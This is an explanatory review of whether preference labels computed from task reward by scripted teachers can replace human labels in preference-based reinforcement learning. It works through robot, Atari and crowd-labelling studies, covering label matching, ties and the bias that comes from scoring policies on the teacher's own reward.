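# Whether preference labels computed from task reward can replace human preference labels

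## How preference labels are made, by people and from task reward

In reinforcement learning, a machine acts, a rule scores the result, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The rule is easy to write for a board game but hard to write for most of what people want from a robot or a chat program. Preference-based reinforcement learning avoids this problem by showing a person two behaviours, asking which is better, and working out a scoring rule from many such answers, each recorded as a preference label.

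Collecting thousands of human preference labels is slow, so researchers often compute the labels instead. They pick a task that already has a scoring rule, and a program marks whichever of two behaviours scored higher as the preferred one. The computed label has the same format as a human one, and the training algorithm treats both the same way.

A robot arm that has to move a mug from the sink to a shelf receives a description of its situation many times a second. This description, which includes its joint angles and the position of the mug, is called the state. The arm responds to each state with an action, such as a small turn of the wrist. The rule that turns states into actions is its policy, usually a neural network. The task reward is the number that the environment or an automatic checker gives the arm for its behaviour. A sparse reward could be 1 when the mug reaches the shelf and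 0 at every other moment. A dense reward would give the arm a number at every step, such as how many centimetres the mug moved towards the shelf. The return is the sum of the rewards over a stretch of behaviour, and training looks for a policy with a high return. A segment is a short piece of the recorded behaviour, such as two seconds of states and actions.

Under either reward, an arm that spills water over the counter scores as well as one that doesn't. The engineer can add penalties for spills, knocked plates, and so on, or avoid having to list them by asking people to compare clips.

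### Learning from comparisons

Most later work builds on the method that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. It runs as a loop:

1. The policy acts for a while, and a program cuts pairs of segments from the record.
2. A person watches each pair as two video clips and picks the better one, calls them equally good, or answers that they can't compare them.
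3. A second neural network, the reward model, trains on all the labels so far until its scores reproduce them.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to earn high scores from the reward model. The changed policy produces new behaviour, and the loop starts again.

Contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair of clips, each one to two seconds long. Each task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. People judged less than 1% of the agent's behavior, and the reward model scored the rest.

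With so few labels, the choice of pairs matters. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the labels, drew about ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and sent people the pairs on which the three models' predictions differed most. They admitted the method was crude, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

It also matters that people keep labeling clips throughout training. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that no early clip showed, and the reward model has to extrapolate. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training, the results could be bizarre. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless volleys.

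### Turning labels into scores

To fit the reward model, the algorithm needs a formula that connects scores with choices. Nearly all of this research uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write $R_A$ and $R_B$ for the reward model's scores, summed over segments A and B. The probability that a judge prefers A is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

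The right-hand form follows from dividing top and bottom by $e^{R_A}$. As Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, only the difference between the two totals matters. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Adding the same constant to both totals changes no prediction, so comparisons can establish that one clip is better than another but not that either is good.

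Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the reward model gave a low probability to the answer that the judge actually chose:

$$L = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \left[\, y_A \log P(A \succ B) + y_B \log P(B \succ A) \,\right]$$

If the judge chose A, $y_A = 1$ and $y_B = 0$. If the judge chose B, $y_A = 0$ and $y_B = 1$. For a tie, both are 0.5. Pairs that the judge could not compare are excluded.

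If the reward model scores A at 3.0 and B at 2.5, the difference is 0.5, and the formula gives A a probability of 0.62 and B 0.38. This pair adds 0.47 to the loss if the judge chose A, 0.97 if the judge chose B, and 0.72 if the judge called a tie. Minimizing the loss pushes the two scores further apart when the label is A and pulls them together when it is a tie.

People sometimes press the wrong button even in easy cases, but under the plain formula errors vanish when the gap is large enough. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

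### The scripted teacher

A scripted teacher is a program that takes the person's place in step 2. It adds up the task reward over each segment and labels the segment with the larger return as better. The rest of the loop is unchanged, so the reward model still learns its scores from labels, and the policy still trains on those scores without access to the task reward.

Suppose segments A and B again have returns of 3.0 and 2.5, this time in true task reward. The scripted teacher labels A as better every time. A judge who followed the Bradley-Terry formula would choose A about 62% of the time, if one point of return counts as one point in the exponent. If every reward were multiplied by ten, that judge would choose A more than 99% of the time. The scripted teacher behaves like the limit of this process, where any difference in return decides the label.

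A certain label also hides the size of the gap. The scripted teacher gives the same answer for 3.0 against 2.5 as for 3.0 against nothing. This doesn't stop training, because, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes, a reward model can approach certainty simply by making its scores larger. But it has to piece together how much better one segment is, if it can, from how both rank against many others. (Return is the usual quantity to compare, though the same paper also computes labels from regret, roughly how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour.)

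How often ties occur depends on the kind of reward. Under dense reward, two segments almost never have the same total, so the program nearly always prefers one. Under sparse reward, both segments often earn zero. This happened in some of the Atari games Christiano and colleagues used, and their program recorded a tie. They did not think this was a serious problem, since ties never made up a large majority of their data. It would be a serious problem for the mug robot, which earns its single point at the shelf. Nearly every two-second segment earns 0, so the label is a tie even if one clip shows the arm gripping the mug and the other shows it hitting the tap.

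### Five imperfect teachers

Early papers tested their methods on perfect scripted teachers, which made the problem look easier than it is. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built *B-Pref*, a benchmark of simulated walking and robot-arm tasks with imperfect teachers. They created these teachers by changing the perfect scripted teacher in one way at a time.

| Teacher (name in B-Pref) | What changes | Label for returns of 3.0 and 2.5 |
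|---|---|---|
| Random (Stoc) | The program draws the label from the Bradley-Terry formula at unit scale | The 3.0 segment in 62% of cases |
| Short-sighted (Myopic) | Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the step after it | Depends on which segment ends better |
| Mistaken (Mistake) | The program flips one label in ten | The 3.0 segment in 90% of cases |
| Skipping (Skip) | The program discards a pair if both returns fall below a threshold | None, if the threshold is above 3.0 |
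| Tie-giving (Equal) | The program records a tie if the returns differ by less than a threshold | A tie, if the threshold is above 0.5 |

The short-sighted teacher imitates a viewer who mostly remembers the end of the clip. In a 50-step segment, it gives the first step about 0.6% of the weight of the last. The thresholds for skipping and ties equal a tenth of the reward the current policy earns on average over a segment of that length, so they rise as the robot improves.

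Lee and colleagues then trained two leading algorithms on labels from each teacher. They divided each algorithm's return by that of an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained on the task reward itself. Labels from the mistaken and random teachers often led to poor policies. Skipping pairs and allowing ties did little harm, and on the harder task of four-legged walking they even gave better results than perfect labels. I would not conclude much about people from that, but it suggests that forcing a choice between two nearly equal segments can do more harm than good.

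Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) developed *RIME* to address the harm that can result when one preference label in ten is wrong. The method drops labels that conflict with the reward model's predictions and reverses those that conflict most. This makes sense if each pair has one right answer and a conflicting label is a mistake.

All five B-Pref teachers satisfy that condition because they work from the same reward function. Each simulates one imperfect judge with one goal. If the random or the mistaken teacher labels the same pair enough times, the majority of its labels will agree with the plain scripted teacher. Lee and colleagues note that other researchers could combine several faults in one teacher, but the combination would still have only one goal. No setting simulates a household in which one person wants the mug moved fast and another wants it moved gently. Kim, Lee and colleagues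 (2026) observe in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* that most studies in the field still treat all labels as coming from one kind of labeller.

### Why researchers compute labels

Human labels for a single training run can be inexpensive. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Comparing methods takes many more labels. Lee and colleagues ran each setting ten times, with up to 20,000 labels per run on the robot-arm tasks. At four seconds per label, a person would have to watch clips for more than 220 hours to produce one line on a graph at that maximum. Another method can't simply reuse the labels, because its policy will produce different clips. Labels for language models cost more because a judge has to read two full answers. Lambert estimates that each human label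 costs about $1 to more than $10, compared with less than one cent for a label from an AI model.

A program labels a pair at once and gives the same pair the same label every time, which matters as much as the money it saves. Because the task reward is known, researchers can also measure how well the trained policy does. For these reasons, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, want computed labels at the core of any test suite, but not alone. They point out that computed labels don't capture how people get tired or distracted, misunderstand the task, contradict their own earlier answers and disagree with each other. Computed labels are still standard. For example, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a way to learn from only ten labelled pairs in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline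 Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, and used scripted teachers to label them in the main experiments.

A scripted teacher needs a task reward, but the purpose of asking people for preferences was to manage without one. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), who use language models as judges in *PrefCLM*, call scripted teachers unsuitable outside controlled tests for this reason. They add that a reward which scores one moment at a time often fails to capture qualities that only show over a whole movement. In a robotics benchmark, then, the scripted teacher stands in for a person who is supposed to provide the labels later.

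When a language model is trained on checkable tasks, a fixed program scores its outputs instead of a person. The program checks each output, for example by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, and the resulting score is called a verifiable reward. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training on such scores. In that paper, the checking program replaces the reward model and gives a fixed positive reward for a correct answer and zero for any other answer.

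That set-up needs no comparisons, though pairing an answer that passes with one that fails produces a computed preference label. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, describes the approach as replacing pairwise human preferences and removing their subjectivity and cost. Lambert is more modest, writing that in current practice, training on preferences mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Verifiable rewards improve performance where a program can check the answer, and developers use both methods on the same model.

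### What "replace" can mean

The claim that computed labels can replace human ones is really three claims, and evidence for one of them can leave the others open.

One way to test whether computed labels agree with human ones is label matching, the share of pairs on which the computed label is the same as the human majority label. This share needs to be read alongside how often people agree among themselves, because a match of 70% would be poor if the judges were nearly unanimous but respectable if they could barely agree.

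Someone who only wants a working robot may care whether computed labels train equally good behaviour, not whether each label matches a person's. The mistaken teacher agrees with the plain one on nine pairs in ten, yet its labels often train badly, so a high match rate doesn't guarantee a good policy. Training can also succeed when the match rate is low. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024), a crowd and a scripted teacher labelled the same clips of a simulated walker learning to run. After the first round, the two sets of labels matched on only 58% of pairs. Yet the policy trained on human labels reached 101% of the return from training directly on the task reward, and the policy trained on computed labels reached 96%.

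Those percentages are biased toward computed labels, because researchers usually evaluate the trained policy with the same task reward used to compute the labels. If a robot learns from human labels to do something that people value but the reward omits, doing it won't raise the policy's score and may lower it.

The hardest claim to support is that computed labels carry the same information about what people want as human labels do. A computed label depends only on the task reward, so even a large number of them contain nothing that the reward leaves out. For example, labels from the mug robot's scripted teacher cannot show that people mind the spilled water. They also leave out the doubt in human answers. Metcalf and colleagues found that in that first round the scripted teacher recorded no ties, while the crowd showed only a weak preference on most pairs. Human labels lose this information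 too if researchers keep only the majority choice, since votes of 26 to 24 and 50 to 0 then produce the same label. Testing this claim takes evidence from outside the reward, such as the individual votes or people's opinions of the finished behaviour.

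## Simulated robots and Atari games: human and computed labels side by side

In the 2017 paper that set out the training loop, Christiano and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label. They trained the same algorithm on labels from people and on labels from a scripted teacher, then scored every policy on the task reward. Later studies have mostly kept this design.

### Eight simulated robots

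The robots were simple figures in a physics simulator: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a swimmer, a "half-cheetah", a four-legged ant, an arm that reaches for a dot, and two carts that balance pendulums. For each robot, one policy learned from 700 human comparisons, and others learned from 350, 700 or 1,400 computed labels. Varying the number of computed labels helps estimate how many are as useful as 700 human ones. If 350 computed labels train a robot about as well, for example, a human label is about half as efficient as a computed one.

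Human labels ranged from half as efficient as computed labels to equally efficient, depending on the robot. With 700 labels, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the task reward, and with 1,400 computed labels it did slightly better. Christiano and colleagues suggest this is because the reward model assigns reward to behaviour that usually comes just before a task reward, so the policy gets guidance earlier.

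The experimental set-up made human and computed labels more likely to agree. The original rewards subtracted points for strong motor forces, which nobody can see in a video, so the researchers removed that penalty. They also gave contractors written instructions that followed the reward. For the hopper, the centre of the robot should move to the right, and if two clips were roughly tied, contractors were to choose the one with the higher centre. Contractors who followed these instructions were applying a rough version of the reward by eye. The result is good evidence that people can do this from short clips, but much weaker evidence of what they would prefer without instructions.

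The results with human labels also come from one training run per robot, while each result with computed labels is an average of five. Runs of the same algorithm can differ a lot, so a gap on any single robot may be due to chance. For the half-cheetah and the reaching arm, one of the researchers did the labelling because time was short.

Human labels clearly beat computed ones on the ant task, which was the exception. The instructions told contractors to judge first by whether the robot was standing upright, and to use speed to the right only as a tie-breaker. Favoring an upright robot turned out to be useful reward shaping, which means rewarding an intermediate state that helps the robot reach the real goal. The task reward already had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful than the instruction.

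The human labels did better because of a rule the researchers wrote, so the result isn't clear evidence in favour of human judgement. A scripted teacher that put upright clips first and compared speed second might have done just as well, but the experiment didn't include one.

### Atari games

For the seven Atari games, contractors played each game for five minutes before labeling, and supplied 5,500 labels per game. The paper is inconsistent about the number of computed labels. Its description repeats the counts from the robot tasks, but its results discuss 3,300. Human labels usually did as well as the same number of computed labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer computed labels (3,300). The human-label results again come from one run per game, while the computed-label results are averaged over three.

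Christiano and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the lag: contractors made mistakes, different contractors judged the same game differently, and they worked at an uneven pace, which could concentrate the labels on a narrow set of situations. The uneven pace is unrelated to how well people judge, and better scheduling could fix it.

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks while avoiding enemies. The policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, while the one trained on computed labels eventually performed close to ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers suspected that the first policy failed because short clips of Q\*bert are confusing to watch.

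Human labels worked better in Enduro, a racing game. An untrained policy steers at random and hardly ever overtakes another car, so neither the score nor labels computed from it give the algorithm much to learn from. People tended to reward any progress towards passing a car. The policy trained on their labels beat one trained directly on the score with the same kind of algorithm, and did about as well as one trained on the score with a different algorithm, DQN. The instructions were only to pass as many cars as possible and not get passed, so people seem to have chosen to reward partial progress themselves.

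*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up with some of the same researchers, examined the reward models as well as the final scores. It used nine games, up to 6,800 labels per game and three runs per setting. In Enduro, the reward models trained on human and computed labels both followed the game score well. In Q\*bert, human labels missed fine differences in score. People also penalised the player's death in places where the game score did not.

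People can judge Q\*bert usefully, however. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) collected 2,000 labelled pairs from crowd workers for each of five games. In Q\*bert, policies trained on the human labels averaged 11,302 points, against 8,171 for those trained on computed labels. In Breakout, the averages were 33.5 with human labels and 3.0 with computed ones. In Boxing, Enduro and Pong, the difference was well within the variation between the three runs.

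Yuan and colleagues prepared their workers more carefully. They showed each worker five worked examples, checked the labels against a small set of expert answers, and discarded those below an accuracy threshold. This probably removed many careless mistakes. It could also have removed honest disagreement with the experts, so the human labels used in training were closer to a single agreed standard than the crowd's original answers were. Training also differed, because these policies learned from a fixed record of play and never played the game themselves. With so many changes at once, nobody can tell which one improved the result on Q\*bert.

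### Comparisons on recorded behaviour

Learning from a fixed record is called offline reinforcement learning, and most of the later comparisons use it. It lets a person and a program label exactly the same pairs, which makes the comparison cleaner in that respect. Scores on the walking and maze tasks are usually computed from the task reward and scaled so that a policy acting at random gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

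For *Preference Transformer* (2023), Kim, Park and colleagues themselves labelled between 100 and 1,000 pairs of three-second clips per dataset. In one example pair from AntMaze, a task in which a four-legged ant has to find its way through a maze, the human teacher took account of the direction the ant was heading and the scripted teacher did not. In another, the scripted teacher chose the ant that was closer to the goal even though it had flipped over, while the human teacher chose the other one. In an example with the two-legged walker, the scripted teacher did not account for the robot falling down.

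The flipped ant example is odd because the paper describes the AntMaze reward as sparse, so two clips that both miss the goal should tie. The scripted teacher presumably used some measure of distance here. Either way, these pairs show what a reward can miss, but not how often this happens. Kim and colleagues report that disagreement was "quite high across all tasks".

As with the 2017 ant, the AntMaze researchers gave the human teachers a rule, which was to mark down an ant that was falling or moving away from the goal, even if it was closer to the goal than the other ant. So the researchers knew in advance that distance alone was a poor guide, but they accounted for this only in the human instructions, not in the program.

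They then trained three kinds of reward model on each set of labels and used them to train policies. The plain model scores each moment separately. The second uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier moments. Their own Preference Transformer also uses earlier moments, but can give some more weight than others. The table gives average scores over eight runs, with success rates for the robot arm.

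| Reward model | AntMaze: scripted / human | Hopper and walker: scripted / human | Robot arm: scripted / human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 26 / 20 | 80 / 62 | 77 / 73 |
| Recurrent | 39 / 24 | 86 / 71 | 73 / 69 |
| Preference Transformer | 50 / 49 | 80 / 84 | 78 / 75 |

On the hopper and walker, human labels look much worse than computed labels with the plain model but slightly better with the Preference Transformer. Both comparisons use the same labels, so the labels alone can't explain the difference. A likely explanation is that the scripted teacher adds up one score per moment, a rule the plain model can represent. If a person's judgment depends on what happened earlier in the clip, the plain model can't represent it, and those labels look like errors.

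The near-tie on AntMaze is also less reliable than it looks, because opposite gaps in the two large mazes mostly cancel in the average. In one, the Preference Transformer scored 45 with scripted labels and 20 with human labels. In the other, it scored 23 with scripted labels and 42 with human labels.

An, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe a further problem with AntMaze in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*. The recorded data are meant for a goal that moves between attempts, but a bug in the test environment keeps it in one place. When they fixed the bug, the scores of a standard algorithm trained on the task reward itself fell from 55–66 to 2–15. They left AntMaze out of their study for this reason, and the AntMaze column above is less reliable than the other two.

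An and colleagues tested a method that skips the reward model and trains the policy to act more like the preferred segment than the rejected one. They compared it with two versions of the Preference Transformer, which learned rewards the same way but trained the policy with different algorithms, IQL and CQL. When they replaced human labels with scripted ones, their method and the IQL version performed about as well as before, but the CQL version did much worse. They conclude that researchers should not treat human and scripted labels as interchangeable. That seems right. The results also mean that a study with only one training algorithm could have reached either conclusion, depending on which algorithm it used.

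### The 2026 comparison and its walking gap

In June 2026 Luu and colleagues reported an average of 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones. The text mentions six datasets, but the table lists seven: three for the hopper and walker, and four for a robot arm that opens a door, opens a drawer, slides a plate or sweeps a puck into a hole. Each result is an average over five training runs with different random seeds. Four people with no robotics background labelled the arm tasks. For the hopper and walker, the researchers reused Kim and colleagues' labels.

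Nearly all the difference between scripted and human labels comes from the two walker datasets. On the one that mixes expert and mediocre walking, the score was 108.1 with scripted labels and 90.8 with human labels. On the other, the scores were 66.3 and 59.4, respectively. Across the remaining five datasets, human labels were ahead by about 0.4 points on average, which is far too small to be meaningful.

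The 17-point gap may be due more to learning from only ten labels than to the people who gave them. Luu and colleagues' method spreads the labels from ten pairs to 10,000 others by visual similarity, so one unusual judgement could affect a large part of the training data. Kim and colleagues had already trained on the full set of 100 human labels for that dataset, and scored 110 with either human or computed labels. People may well still judge walking differently from the reward, since the labelling instructions said to mark down a walker that slips or uses only one leg, even if it travels further.

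Luu and colleagues also replaced every reward in that walker dataset with zero, and the standard offline algorithm still scored 100.7. Half the recordings show expert walking, and offline algorithms tend to stay close to the behavior in their data, so the policy can do well there without labels. The human labels gave a lower score than the zero rewards. On the hopper dataset recorded from a half-trained policy, zero rewards gave only 28.0 and true rewards 87.5, so that dataset is a much better test of labels.

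The comparison of teachers leaves out that hopper dataset, so its average excludes the clearest failure of computed labels. Luu and colleagues found that scripted labels didn't work on the dataset with any of the methods they tried, even in large numbers, and used human labels in their main experiments instead. But scripted labels did work there for the Preference Transformer, which scored 94 with them and 85 with human labels.

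### Which tasks separate people from the program

Agreement is closest on the robot arm tasks. Success means the drawer is open or the can is in the bin, which a viewer can see in a clip and the reward also measures. In both studies with arm tasks, good methods trained about equally well on human or computed labels.

Computed labels are harder to substitute for human labels in walking and navigation tasks, because the reward mostly measures speed or distance, while people also look at posture and direction. Judging by these extra criteria can raise or lower the score. Human labels raised it for the simulated ant, because standing upright helped the ant move, and in Enduro, because approaching other cars led to overtaking them. A preference for a normal gait over a fast limp could lower it.

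The most extreme case is a simulated hand with 24 joints that handles a pen. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that 60% of human labels on one pen dataset and 55% on another contradict the task reward. The paper treats this as noise and shows, on a different robot, that training gets worse as random errors approach 50%. But random labels would contradict the reward only half the time, so at 60% the labelers may have been following some other standard. An and colleagues trained on human labels for the same two datasets and scored 76 and 75, well above the 54 and 51 of the better algorithm trained on the task reward, so the human labels are unlikely to be worthless.

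Yuan and colleagues wrote a driving reward with eight components, then measured success independently of it, by how often the car completed its manoeuvre. On left turns, the car succeeded 70% of the time when trained on human labels, 52% when trained on scripted labels and 53% when trained directly on the reward. Human labels also did better at cruising, 62% against 55%, and there was no real difference when another car cut in. These figures are averages of only three runs, but the left-turn result is what one would expect if the carefully written reward has a flaw.

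Some behaviours have no task reward from which to compute labels. Christiano and colleagues taught the hopper to do backflips with 900 human comparisons, made in less than an hour. Kim and colleagues later taught it double backflips with 300. A reward model that scored each moment separately failed at the double flip, because the robot's position at one moment doesn't show how many times it has turned. A scripted teacher would have the same problem unless an engineer added a rotation counter to the state.

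## The walking-robot study with fifty people per comparison

A labeller who prefers a limping robot to an upright one may be expressing an opinion or making a mistake, and in most of the studies so far nobody could tell which. To address this, Metcalf and colleagues at Apple showed every pair of clips to fifty people. They then trained robots on the majority answers and compared them with robots trained by the plain scripted teacher.

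### Three tasks, ten rounds

The robot was a two-legged walker from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated tasks, and it had to learn to stand, walk or run. For each task the researchers trained one policy directly on the suite's reward, one on computed labels and one on the crowd's labels. Training lasted 500,000 steps. Labels arrived in ten rounds, the first after 10,000 steps and the last after 190,000.

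The crowd judged 200 pairs in each round. The reward model trained on only 100 of them, and the rest were spares in case some proved unusable. Participants read a description of the task, then chose one clip, the other, "both equal" or "cannot tell". The most common answer became the label. If that answer was "cannot tell", the researchers discarded the pair, which happened to at most 27 pairs in a round. In total, 2,033 people from 46 countries made about 280,000 judgements, an average of 138 each.

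A majority vote of fifty people gives a much cleaner label than robotics projects normally get, so the results make human labels look better than they would with the usual practice of asking one person. The researchers ran each setting with ten random seeds, drawing different sets of 100 pairs from the 200. The spread between runs shows how much the results depend on which pairs go into training. It doesn't show how much a different crowd would have changed them, because all ten runs used the same crowd's answers.

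To score a policy, the researchers divided the reward it earned by the reward that the directly trained policy earned at the same stage, and averaged this ratio over training:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{r_t(\text{policy trained on labels})}{r_t(\text{policy trained on the task reward})}$$

A score of 1 means that the labels worked as well as the reward itself.

### The same clips, judged three ways

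No policy had seen any labels before the first round. The walker had moved at random and then explored for novelty, so the clips were identical for all three tasks. The crowd judged them once as examples of standing, once as walking and once as running. After that round, policies trained on human labels produced different clips from those trained on computed labels, so the first round is the cleanest comparison in the study. The table shows how well the labels matched in that round and the returns after another 20,000 steps of training.

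| Task | Label matching | Return with human labels | Return with computed labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Walk | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Run | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.05 |

Human and computed labels matched least often on running, where the policies ended up closest, and most often on walking, where the policies ended up furthest apart. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that two sets of labels can train similar policies without matching closely.

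That may be true, but the running result is weak evidence for it. Running is the hardest of the three tasks, and the policy with direct access to the reward had probably hardly started learning it that early in training. Any other policy that could barely run would then score about 1, so the labels had little chance to affect the score.

The low match on running may come from the reward formula. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a paper on combining preferences with a rough hand-written reward, prints the suite's formula for walking:

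$$R = R_{\text{stand}} \times \frac{5R_{\text{move}}+1}{6}$$

$R_{\text{stand}}$ measures how high and how upright the torso is. $R_{\text{move}}$ rises from 0 at a standstill to 1 at the target speed, which is 1 metre per second for walking and 8 for running. Under the walking reward, a robot that drifts forward at 1 metre per second gets six times as much reward as an equally upright one that stands still. With the running target in the same formula, the drifting robot gets only about 1.6 times as much. The robots in the first clips were far below running speed, so the scripted teacher for running must have been comparing mostly posture. People who were asked which clip was the better example of running probably paid more attention to forward movement.

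### What a tie is worth

The scripted teacher recorded no ties in the first round, so every pair the crowd called a tie counts as a mismatch. The match rate therefore can't reach 1, even if the crowd and the scripted teacher agree on every other pair. Ties were about equally common on all three tasks, so they lower all three match rates but don't explain why running has the lowest.

Even when the crowd did pick a side, it was often divided. The researchers scored each vote from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous one. If a share $p$ of the votes goes to one clip and the rest to the other, the score is

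$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}-1}{\sqrt{2}-1}$$

Most first-round pairs scored below 0.4, which corresponds to a vote of 40 to 10. The researchers call these pairs "weak preference", so the term covers anything from an even split to a fairly clear majority.

Metcalf and colleagues think that human labels trained better policies in the first round because they included ties. Early clips show a robot flailing on the floor, and one flail may earn slightly more reward than another. The scripted teacher labels the first as better with full certainty, so the reward model has to learn some difference that explains the label. A tie instead trains it to score the two about the same. This explanation fits the B-Pref result that a teacher that gives ties sometimes outperforms a perfect one. Metcalf and colleagues did not test it, though they could have done so easily by giving the scripted teacher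 a threshold for ties and having it relabel the same 173 usable pairs.

### The gap that opened after the last round

Metcalf and colleagues summarise the rest of training as a reversal, with human labels better at the start and computed labels better at the end. The average returns look like this:

| Steps | Stand: human / computed | Walk: human / computed | Run: human / computed |
|---|---|---|---|
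| 0 to 190,000 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.42 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.91 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

Human labels led only in the first round. Over the whole labelling period, the two kinds of label did equally well, and the differences in the first row are much smaller than the spread between runs. The later lead for computed labels is much better supported, because the standard deviations in the second row are only 0.03 to 0.05.

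The gap opened only in the last 310,000 steps, when each policy trained on a reward model that no longer received new labels. On standing, the policy with computed labels kept improving until it nearly caught up with direct training, while the policy with human labels stopped improving. The reward model trained on the crowd's labels was apparently unreliable for behaviour better than any the crowd had judged. More rounds of labelling might have helped, although the policy with computed labels improved without them.

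Metcalf and colleagues suspect that people struggle to compare clips once every clip looks roughly right. *DAPPER* (2025) measured that difficulty with a simulated four-legged robot. Five people watched a reference video and then said which of two other clips was closer to it in body height and tilt, for 105 pairs. They could not decide in around 60% of cases when the two clips were about equally close, but they always could when the difference was large. When they did decide, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difficulty.

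If the same thing had happened to the walker, ties should have become more common late in training. They did for walking and running, after about 110,000 steps, but for standing they kept becoming less common. The explanation therefore doesn't account for standing, which has by far the largest gap.

### More agreement, lower scores

The crowd's agreement with itself makes this stranger. The researchers measured it with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

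$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is how often two judges of the same pair give the same answer, and $P_e$ is how often they would agree if everyone answered at random with the same overall frequencies. If chance agreement were 40%, a kappa of 0.1 would mean that two judges agreed 46% of the time, and a kappa of 0.45 would mean they agreed 67% of the time.

Across the three tasks, agreement between people, measured by kappa, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. It was lowest when human labels trained better policies than computed labels did, and highest just before human labels began to train worse ones. The paper lists as a finding that labelling becomes challenging as the robot improves, but its discussion of kappa suggests the opposite, that the choice becomes easier because one clip in a pair is more often clearly better.

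The standing task favours the second reading. By the eighth round, the fifty judges agreed strongly on most standing pairs. Yet over the whole of training, their choices matched the scripted teacher's less often on standing than on any other task, and the reward often ranked the clips the other way. Independent mistakes would not produce this pattern, but it would arise if the judges shared an idea of good standing that differs from the reward, or if they misread the video in the same way, for example because the camera angle hid how high the torso was.

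A common way to clean up crowd labels is to keep only the pairs people agree on. Metcalf and colleagues tried this with the first-round labels. On walking, a policy trained on the 100 pairs with the most agreement scored 0.56, compared with 0.87 for 100 random pairs and 0.49 for the 100 with the least agreement. On standing, the scores were 0.55, 0.66 and 0.44, in the same order. High agreement came out ahead only on running, by 1.08 to 1.01, a difference within the noise.

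The filter was not very selective. Only about 30 pairs per task had at least moderate agreement, so people still disagreed on most of the 100 "high-agreement" pairs. With 173 usable pairs, the 100 with the highest agreement and the 100 with the lowest shared 27. Still, the large drop on walking is a reason for caution about filtering by agreement. Pairs that everyone agrees on tend to be obvious, and a reward model trained only on obvious pairs learns little about close ones. The filter may also remove honest disagreement along with mistakes.

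### Scored on the scripted teacher's own reward

All these returns are calculated from the reward that the scripted teacher used to make its labels, so they omit anything the crowd taught that isn't part of that reward. The score of 0.61 for standing could therefore mean that human labelling failed, or that it successfully taught a different kind of standing. By the suite's formula, a walker that holds a steady crouch, with its torso perfectly upright at a height of 0.86 metres, earns about 0.61 of the maximum. A walker that stands at full height a little over half the time and lies flat for the rest earns about the same, although an observer could easily tell the two apart.

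The reward can also score behaviour too highly. Metcalf and colleagues looked at an example of the walking that the crowd had taught and found that the robot was running, with both feet off the ground in one frame. The robot lost no points for this, because the reward stays constant above the target speed. The task could reasonably be defined differently. *Residual Reward Models* describes a reward written by the language model GPT-5, which was given the task of making the walker "walk normally" and was not shown the suite's reward. GPT-5's version penalises going faster than 1 metre per second.

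This bias strengthens the early result, because human labels beat computed labels in the first round even when scored on the scripted teacher's own reward. It weakens the late result, in which human labels fell behind. That deficit is ambiguous at least until new judges watch the finished walkers and say which stands better. There is some reason to expect them to prefer the walkers trained on human labels. In the driving tasks that Yuan and colleagues scored by completed manoeuvres, human labels did much better than computed ones on left turns.

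Metcalf and colleagues conclude that their results justify using scripted teachers to develop methods and to test which parts of a method matter, but add that findings made this way may not hold for human labels late in training. Even the first conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Researchers developing methods need to know whether a method that beats another with computed labels also beats it with human labels. This study couldn't test that because it trained every policy with the same preference-learning method. An and colleagues found that the effect of swapping one kind of label for the other can depend on the algorithm.

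### Later tests with people

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that human tests remain scarce in robotics. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of work from 2012 to 2024 in which fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested on anyone but their authors. The newer human studies have far fewer participants than Metcalf and colleagues' study, but several bear on its results.

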